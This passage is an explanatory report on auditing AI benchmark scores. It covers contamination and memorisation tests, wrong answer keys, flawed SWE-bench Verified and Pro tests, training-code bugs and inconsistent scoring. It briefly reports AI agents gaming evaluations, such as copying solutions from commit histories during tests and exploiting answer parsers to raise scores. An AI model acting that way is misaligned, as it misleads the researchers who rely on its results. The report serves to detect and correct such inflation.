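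Searches of this kind miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the CodeForces programming contests. No single filter they tried, including those that AI companies have described, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

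To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on text that only resembled the questions barely changed accuracy. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data they searched, so the experiment estimates how much training on reworded questions can raise accuracy, but not how inflated published MuSR scores are.

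The result also casts doubt on the common practice of dropping leaked questions and reporting the score on the rest. A researcher might drop 50 leaked questions from a test of 500. If training on those 50 helps a model answer others from the same benchmark, its score on the remaining 450 will still overstate its general ability.

### Asking the model to complete the questions

Most companies do not release their training data, so an outsider usually has to test the model itself. The truncated-question test, which checks whether a model can complete a question from its opening, requires only the ability to prompt the model, but some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem, Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly, and it and Qwen2.5-Math-7B each completed 5% of the newer LiveMathBench. A completion rate is therefore hard to interpret without a second model and a newer set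 of questions for comparison.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers gave four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out another question from the benchmark along with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems. One reproduced HumanEval problem included the original's spelling mistake. The reproduced questions were not in the prompt, so guesswork cannot explain these results.

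A score of zero is much less informative. None of the four models wrote out a MATH-500 problem, but MATH-500 is a selection from a larger collection. A model that had learned the whole collection in its original order might continue with problems outside the selection, which the test would not count. The test would also miss a question the model had learned with different wording.

Finding the leaked questions isn't enough to measure how much they raised the score. The researchers recalculate each score with every leaked question marked wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K result from 91.2% to 17.2%. This is very pessimistic, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. By their figures, ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If both groups are equally hard and the model really hadn't seen the others, leakage added about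 5 points to the total, not 74. The second condition is doubtful because the test can miss memorised questions, so the true inflation may well be larger.

Another test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should not, so the comparison gives a valid significance test without access to the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the test detects exposure to the file as a whole but misses questions that reached the model in paraphrase or one at a time.

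### Comparing old questions with new ones

Newly written questions directly measure how far a model's score falls when memory can't help, without the need to catch the model reciting anything. Shao and colleagues' results allow a small comparison of this kind, because the AIME competition has new problems each year. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because there are just 30 problems a year and each is worth 3.3 points.

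A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder. Suppose that a model suspected of having seen the old questions in training falls from 80% on those to 65% on the new ones, while a model known to have seen neither set falls from 70% to 60%. The second model's fall suggests that difficulty accounts for about 10 points of the first model's fall, leaving about 5 for familiarity. Without such a comparison, the effects of difficulty and familiarity are hard to separate. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two models attempted 89 coding tasks and then altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 13.3 points and Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost 15.8. Both may have relied on familiarity with the originals, but the altered tasks may also have been harder for any model.

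A model's score can benefit from prior information even when the test is new and private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways this can happen, and keeping the questions private prevents only the first, exposure to the questions themselves. A model may have been exposed to the documents the questions were based on, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test. In a forecasting test, it may already have information about how the events turned out. It may also have been trained on so many questions of the same pattern that it can answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Changing names and numbers in the questions, or adding irrelevant details, can expose this last problem.

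The fifth route is for an agent to find the answers during the test. This matters especially in automated research, where agents often have web access and can read files. In a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench, the correct fix may still be in the project's version history. Auditing the benchmark in advance can't rule this out, because it depends on what the agent does in each run, so somebody has to read the logs.

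Angulo and colleagues recommend recording the status of each route next to the score, with "unknown" as a permitted entry. None of the 41 model reports and evaluation papers they audited addressed all five routes, though their coders often disagreed about how to classify the documents. For the AgentRxiv experiments, the entry for whether gpt-4o mini had seen MATH-500 would be "unknown". The later gains on three other benchmarks make it less likely that recall of MATH-500 answers explains the whole improvement, but recall may still have helped.

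### Finding wrong entries in the answer key

A benchmark that no model was trained on can still have wrong answers in its key. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that such errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong. They also cite a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, where 62% had annotation errors. These rates are not directly comparable. HumanEval, for example, grades programs by running tests, so a faulty reference solution doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong grade.

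Wrong answers in a key limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 25 answers in a key of 500, or 5%, are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly disagrees with all 25 and scores 95%. A model that scores 97% has matched the key 485 times, but only 475 entries are right, so it must have given the wrong answer on at least 10 of the 25. In general, if a share *w* of the key is wrong and a model scores *s*, it matches wrong entries on at least *s* + *w* − 1 of all questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. If more than 1.4% of that key is wrong, some of the model's answers that were marked correct were wrong.

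A model can match a wrong entry in the answer key without having seen the key. It may make the same natural mistake as the person who wrote the key, such as forgetting a case, or may pick the same wrong option by chance when a multiple-choice question omits the right one. Matching an arbitrary error is more suspicious. If somebody typed 48 instead of 84, a model that works out the problem will hardly ever answer 48, so several matches of this kind are strong evidence that the model has seen the key.

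When scores are close to 100%, wrong answers in the key can also rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose method A solves 99% of the problems and never matches a wrong answer in the key, so it scores about 94%. Method B solves 95% of the problems that have correct answers in the key and matches all 25 wrong ones, so it scores about 95%. Agents that keep only the higher-scoring method will choose B, and further improvement against the same key will favour methods that reproduce its errors.

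An audit can start with the questions where a strong model disagrees with the answer key. If 25 of the key's 500 answers are wrong, a model that is right on 96% of the other 475 questions will disagree with about 19 correct answers. If it also disagrees with all 25 wrong ones, a person who checks these 44 or so questions will find every error. But this search misses the wrong answers that inflate the model's score, because the model agrees with them. Using several models helps only if they don't make the same mistakes and weren't trained on the same leaked key.

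Checking a random sample avoids that blind spot. If 100 randomly chosen entries are all correct, the error rate is probably below 3%, because at 3% a sample with no errors would occur only about one time in twenty. That still allows up to 15 wrong entries in an answer key of 500. If all of them favoured one method, they could account for a gain of up to 6 points, because each can count that method's wrong answer as right and the other method's right answer as wrong, shifting the gap by two questions.

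The most efficient way to check a claim that one method beats another is to read the questions on which the two gave different answers. When both give the same answer, an accurate grader marks them the same way, so an error in the answer key can't create or hide a difference between them. In the invented case of the rounded decimals, this check would have led an auditor straight to the 40 faulty entries. In the AgentRxiv experiment, the best method had 40 more accepted answers than the baseline, so there would be at least 40 questions to read, and probably more, because the best method may also have missed some that the baseline got right. A mathematician could read them in a few days, which is little work compared with the uncertainty it would remove from 160 reports.

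The person checking should not know which method produced which answer, and should review accepted answers as well as rejected ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the grader missed an equivalent form. A method that scores 78% on MATH-500 has 110 rejected answers. At that rate, an auditor who reviewed only that method's rejected answers would restore about 18 of them and raise its score by 3.6 points, while the baseline's score would not change. Once the key is correct, the researchers can regrade the stored answers of every method, including the baseline, without rerunning the experiments.

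## Checking the automatic tests that grade the answers

Benchmarks for coding agents grade with tests, which are small programs that run the changed code and check what it does. A program can grade the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a key, but there are usually many ways to fix a bug, and no key could list them all.

The best known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. It uses bug reports and requests ("issues") that the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. For each task, an agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). The harness applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the maintainers' fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after that fix,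 so they catch patches that break something else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

### How a test can misjudge a patch

The maintainers wrote the tests to confirm their own fixes, so the tests may reject other correct ones. In one task, a date form in Django, a framework for building websites, crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the hidden test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch could reasonably return whatever the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but would then fail the test.

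Tests can also require features that the task never mentions. The maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in a function with a single change. The SWE-bench task built from that change describes one of the faults, but its tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only that fault will fail.

Other tests check too little. In another Django task, the code must pass a database password to a second program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test uses only a password stored as text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that passed this test but mishandle a password stored as a number.

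Tests of the first two kinds lower scores, and weak tests raise them. Strict tests can also change the ranking of methods, because anything that leads an agent to the maintainers' particular choice raises its score. Suppose fifty experiments try an instruction telling the agent to recall how later versions of the project handle the problem. The instruction could raise the score in all fifty without helping the agent fix any more bugs. The faulty key in the invented mathematics example rewarded rounding in a similar way.

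### Expert screening and the first audit

OpenAI recognised in 2024 that many of the tests were unfair and paid for 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes (OpenAI, 2024). Three developers separately rated how clear each task's description was and how fair its tests were, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on which its model GPT-4o scored 33.2%, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks cannot explain the whole improvement.

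For the next eighteen months, developers routinely quoted Verified scores when they announced new models. Then, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised them to stop. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (82). By OpenAI's percentages, 49 of these had tests that were too strict, 26 had tests for features missing from the description, and 7 had other faults.

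The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as the share of the whole benchmark. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, and the number could be higher because OpenAI did not review the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests because it sampled frequently failed tasks, and a test that accepts bad patches makes a task easier to pass.

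OpenAI's other reason for abandoning Verified was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. Each model reproduced the maintainers' fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks.

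GPT-5 could see the solution while it asked the questions, so it might have given details away. OpenAI had a second AI judge check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples it published. The results are good evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many, so nobody can use the results to correct a score.

Leaked solutions distort scores most when the tests are too strict. One task asks for an improvement to pylint, a program that checks Python code, but the task's tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. A model that has seen pylint's later code may know the name, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it can write a good fix and still fail.

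### The replacement and the second audit

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a data company, had released this harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its task descriptions include a list of requirements, intended to give the agent details it would otherwise have to guess to pass the tests. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

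An objection titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation. It reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with Claude's help, which found that many of the tests barely checked the feature in question. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In another, a test expects the wrong result from an "is not one of" operator, so a correct patch fails. The audit relied heavily on one model's reading of the tests, but its random sample could reveal weak tests that a search through failures would miss.

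OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

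Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If one in ten of those were also broken, the human count of broken tasks would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. But the reviewers may have been too quick to call tasks broken, because they saw only tasks the filter had flagged and could consult its analysis after forming a first opinion. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have shown how often the filter misses a broken task and how often reviewers call a task broken when the filter had not flagged it.

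The two reviews differed most over weak tests. Engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Anyone who starts from a failed attempt may easily overlook weak tests, because they don't explain the failure.

### What it means to pass a broken task

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. If 200 are broken, as the agents counted, 531 are sound and the minimum is 56. Both minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of the 482 sound tasks, about 153 of its passes were on broken ones.

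Some of these passes are probably incomplete patches that got through weak tests. The engineers counted about 69 tasks whose main fault was weak tests. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with a different main fault, typically a test that requires something the task description leaves unspecified or contradicts. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives at least 26.

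A model can pass such a task honestly, because a task that reviewers call broken may be unfair without being impossible. For example, the model may guess the maintainers' choice if that choice follows the project's habits. But it may also remember the solution from training or find it during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

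The evidence on memorisation is mixed. In February, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it added a footnote to the model's Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. A pass alone doesn't show whether a model remembered the unstated details or guessed them. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for these details with and without access to the project's code. A model that supplies them without the code is more likely to be remembering them.

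The same calculation gives a more extreme result for Verified. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on September 1, 2026, with 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks lie outside the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed, so Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82. OpenAI had described those tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Either the model had details that it was not given with the tasks, or many of the tasks were less badly broken than OpenAI thought, or both.

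### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Before OpenAI's audits, the usual figure for errors in Verified was much lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) put it at 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions at the time had solved, checked 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%.

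Part of the gap between this figure and OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% arises because OpenAI's reviewers found faults at a higher rate. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 tasks would have contained about 48 flawed ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. Chance in a sample of 40 does not explain the difference, since it would allow a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, and OpenAI's rate was 59.4%. Brand and Denain were not lenient either, since they say they deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid. Their sample also came from tasks that every leading system had failed, where one would expect more faults. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers, with six or more engineers per task and a larger record of failed attempts, noticed faults that the smaller check had missed.

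By September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carried the label "Flawed" and gave 5–10% as a previous estimate, with no new figure.

Aggarwal and Hu avoided the selection problem by checking every task. They gave two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both judges flagged it. On 206 tasks whose status was already fairly clear from human audits and agents' results, the judges caught 89% of the tasks that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The judges then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

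| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Judged flawed | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 that five top systems failed | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | all 500 | 117, strict tests only | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
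| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | all 731 | 258, strict tests only | 35% |

To check the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the suspect requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. The patches came from the 30 best submissions, and 61% of them now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also made Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, although the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges. If every newly accepted patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit because some of the patches are surely wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer check.

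Strict tests do less harm when the patches they reject are wrong anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review 31 patches that Verified's tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and they found valid patches rejected on only one task. This does not contradict the audits, which checked whether the tests would reject a correct patch that somebody could reasonably write, whereas METR checked only patches that agents had written. Strict tests therefore do more harm as models improve and more of the patches the tests reject are correct.

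### Patches that pass and should not

METR's main study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covered patches that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the results to allow for the reviewers' strictness. After scaling, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Many were rejected for poor style, which the tests were never meant to measure, so this figure is an estimate of how useful the patches are and overstates how often the tests accept faulty behaviour.

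Yu and colleagues looked for faulty behaviour directly by having a language model write extra tests for the code each fix touches. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. New tests can also be too strict, so the team had a model look for requirements specific to the maintainers' fix and relax them. How close the 20% is to the true share of wrong patches depends on how well that worked.

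These corrections move scores in opposite directions. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 points, while looser tests would raise a typical submission's score by about 9 points in Aggarwal and Hu's upper estimate. A total score could therefore be roughly right because the errors offset each other, even if the comparison between two methods is wrong. The corrections changed the rank of all 30 submissions in the first study and 28 of 30 in the second.

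One estimate covers both of Pro's error rates. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported it in May 2026, citing a test by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them three times. An AI judge then labeled the patches as correct or wrong. Measured against those labels, Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, while DeepSWE's tests accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones.

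If those rates held for every model and task, a method with true accuracy *p* would score 0.085 + 0.675*p* on average. A real improvement of 10 points would raise the score by less than 7, and a model that always wrote correct patches would score 76%. The best reported score is 80.3%, so the rates cannot be the same for every model and task. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and some models may be better than others at matching the details that strict tests check. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison. The result also depends on an AI judge, and VentureBeat's figures do not include the judge's error rate.

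Weak grading is also a problem outside SWE-bench. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs. Many benchmarks for AI vulnerability patching check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The newest model's patches in the study stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61% of the bugs. Some patches made the program reject unusual inputs, including ones it was supposed to handle.

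### Steps for auditing a test-based grader

1. Run the maintainers' fix through the harness several times. It should always pass, and the unchanged code should always fail. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of Verified's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and a failure on such a task may have nothing to do with the patch.

2. For every task, or a random sample if there are too many, list what the tests require and mark what the description does not settle. AI judges can do the first pass, provided somebody measures their error rate on tasks with known faults and on sound ones. The reviewers should not know which tasks models fail.

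3. Prove each suspected fault by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audits a set of 2,265 coding tasks used for training, applies this rule. To show that a test is too strict, its agents must write a different fix that follows the description and fails. To show that a test is too weak, they must find an input on which an accepted patch goes wrong. Somebody still has to decide whether the alternative fix is reasonable, but now there is a specific patch to argue about.

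4. Draw a random sample of patches that passed, and have people who know the project review them without knowing which method produced them. They should record wrong behaviour separately from poor style. If 60 random passes all prove correct, the share of wrong passes is probably below 5%. A sample of failures needs the same treatment.

5. When comparing two methods, begin with the tasks that one passes and the other fails, as with an answer key. Then sample tasks that both pass or both fail, because two patches that both pass can be quite different, and one may be wrong.

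6. Read the logs of passes on tasks whose tests require unstated details, and find out where the agent got them. Later runs should block network access and delete any project history after the date of the issue, as Epoch AI does.

7. Repair the faulty tests, or add the missing requirement to the description. If only the tests have changed, regrading the stored patches is enough. If the description has changed, run all the methods again, because the earlier agents never saw the new requirement. A loosened test must still reject known wrong patches, and a stricter one must accept correct alternatives.

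8. Publish the verdict on each task along with the old and new scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, a researcher with hundreds of results on Verified or Pro cannot remove the tasks OpenAI judged flawed and see which conclusions change.

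## Checking the evaluation and training code

Errors in the training code or evaluation harness can make a result wrong even when the dataset is sound and the tests are fair. Most researchers download one of a handful of open-source packages rather than write this code from scratch, so a single misplaced line can shift the results of otherwise unrelated groups.

### Two bugs that weakened a baseline

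The best-documented case concerns methods for teaching language models to solve mathematics problems. The standard method starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for correct answers. From 2025, a series of papers reported that mixing the two stages works better than doing one after the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced that advantage to faults in the baselines.

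Most of the damage came from DeepSpeed, a package many groups use to train large models. A training program updates the model's weights after each batch of examples. If a batch is too large for the graphics processor's memory, the program splits it into pieces. For each piece, it computes a gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on that piece. It then adds up the gradients and makes a single update. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which makes the update, in the computer's main memory and copy the gradients there. From September 2024, it copied only the gradients from the first piece, so the other pieces had no effect on the model.

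The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training package that can run on DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF should have averaged the model's error over every token (a word or part of a word) in the batch's solutions. Instead, it averaged the error within each piece of the batch and then averaged those results, so a piece with few tokens counted as much as a piece with many.

Suppose a batch has four pieces, whose solutions contain 100, 100, 100 and 700 tokens. The table gives the weight of each piece's average gradient in the update.

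| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| OpenRLHF bug only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| DeepSpeed bug only | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bugs | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the OpenRLHF bug alone, a token in a short piece counts seven times as much as one in the long piece. With both bugs, the model learns nothing from 900 of the 1,000 tokens. The total gradient is also too small, but Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, largely corrects for that, so the lost examples probably did more harm.

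Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the code. With both bugs, the model averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. The average rose to 49.1 with only OpenRLHF repaired, 53.4 with only DeepSpeed repaired, and 54.0 with both repaired. A separately written package, verl, gave 53.8, which is good evidence that no other fault of this size remained.

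In the published comparisons, the DeepSpeed bug affected only the supervised baselines. The groups had trained their new methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but at least one group had trained its baseline in OpenRLHF, which does. A new method could therefore appear to beat supervised training by about five points without being any better. The averaging bug was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too.

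With the bugs fixed, the standard two-stage method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed method. A version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning averaged 55.6. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT still averaged higher, at 62.5 compared with 59.9.

The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which matters because Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen some of the test questions. The standard method averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best published mixed method. HPT's score comes from a paper that used a simpler prompt, which may explain part of the gap. But Limozin and colleagues also list lower scores for two other mixed methods, 14.4 for LUFFY and 15.6 for ReLIFT, and those don't come from papers that used the simpler prompt.

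### How five papers came to agree

The five papers in the comparison did not all make the same mistake.

| Method | Where its supervised baseline came from | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Trained in OpenRLHF | Both bugs |
| ReLIFT | Trained in Llama-Factory | Probably the same bugs, but the exact settings are unpublished |
| Prefix-RFT | Copied from the LUFFY paper | Both bugs, inherited |
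| SRFT | Trained with its own settings | A learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's |
| HPT | Not described in detail | Unknown, though it aimed to follow earlier papers |

Five papers reported that mixing the stages helps, but Prefix-RFT took its baseline figures from LUFFY instead of measuring them again. ReLIFT measured its own baseline, but probably with the same error. SRFT's baseline was low for a different reason. When Limozin and colleagues repeated it, it averaged 48.3 with the published settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. The higher baseline reduced SRFT's lead over supervised training alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

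It is not surprising that unrelated mistakes all lowered the baseline. Researchers have more reason to look for a bug when their new method loses to the baseline than when it wins, so mistakes that favour the new method are more likely to reach publication, even when everybody is honest. An automated system that keeps whatever beats the baseline will have the same bias.

Limozin and colleagues state several limits. They trained only on mathematics and only on these two models. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each, and could not confirm how the ReLIFT and HPT baselines were trained. They also did not test whether a mixed method would add anything on top of correct supervised training, so their results undermine the published comparisons but do not show that mixing is useless. They name seven other methods whose baselines may deserve an audit, but have not shown that the bugs affected those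 baselines.

### How the bug went unnoticed

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the faulty line while fixing a different bug. A counter had run from 1 to 4 during the first update and from 0 to 3 afterwards, so the program copied gradients at the wrong steps. Limozin acknowledges in *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* that someone pointed out the new error in a comment on the change, but it stayed in the code for about a year and a half.

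The program never crashed, and models trained with it still improved, but there were signs of a bug. The program's gradients were much smaller than those from other packages. Earlier papers also used a simplified prompt for Llama because it supposedly could not follow the full one. After correct supervised training, Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty, so researchers seem to have blamed the model for a problem caused by the bug.

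A simple test would have caught the error. Splitting a batch into pieces, or moving the optimizer to main memory, should leave the updated weights the same apart from rounding. Cho made this comparison in *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* for a related DeepSpeed bug, which kept only the last gradient instead of the first. After training on a tiny network, some weights differed by 0.002 before the repair, while the largest difference after it was below 0.00000001. Cho added the comparison to DeepSpeed's automatic tests, which should fail if a later change brings the bug back. DeepSpeed's developers also repaired a third fault, which left the last piece out of the average across processors. Users could notice that fault because training runs that should have matched gave increasingly different results.

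### Scoring the same answers in different ways

Scoring code can affect results as much as training code, and disagreements over it predate automated research. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. One user in a discussion titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported* ran the test with HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and got roughly Meta's figure.

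In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran three programs for scoring MMLU on the same models. The programs gave different scores and ranked some models differently. They used the same questions and answer key but differed in what they counted as a model's answer. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D. HELM required the model to produce the letter itself, so a model that began with "The" got no credit. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

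Each of these rules could be a reasonable choice. But a model capable of answering correctly can still fail under one of them, and some models will lose more points than others. A published score therefore isn't a usable baseline unless it comes with the prompt and the scoring rule. Stanford CRFM later reran MMLU on the major models with standardised prompts and published every prompt and prediction (*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024).

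In mathematics, the harness also has to find the final answer in the model's working and decide whether it equals the key. It may look in the wrong place, or fail to recognise that "1/3" and the same fraction in typesetting code are equal. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face found faults in the scoring of its leaderboard's hardest mathematics questions, then used a more flexible program for reading answers to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on those questions rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

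The average rise of 4.66 points matters mainly because some models gained more than others, as the changes in rank show. The danger is greater for automated research because agents search for whatever raises the score. An instruction such as "put the final answer in a box" can recover answers that the parser was rejecting, and the agents will report the higher score as better reasoning.

### Baselines that were too low

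In 2025, Chandak and colleagues suspected a similar problem in several popular papers on reinforcement learning. They examined seven, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than official figures or a standardised evaluation did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the standardised evaluation.

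Their explanation is that training may mostly have taught the models to cope with a poor test set-up. A researcher can often get the same improvement without training by using the recommended prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the model's word choices are), allowing longer answers, or reading the answers more carefully.

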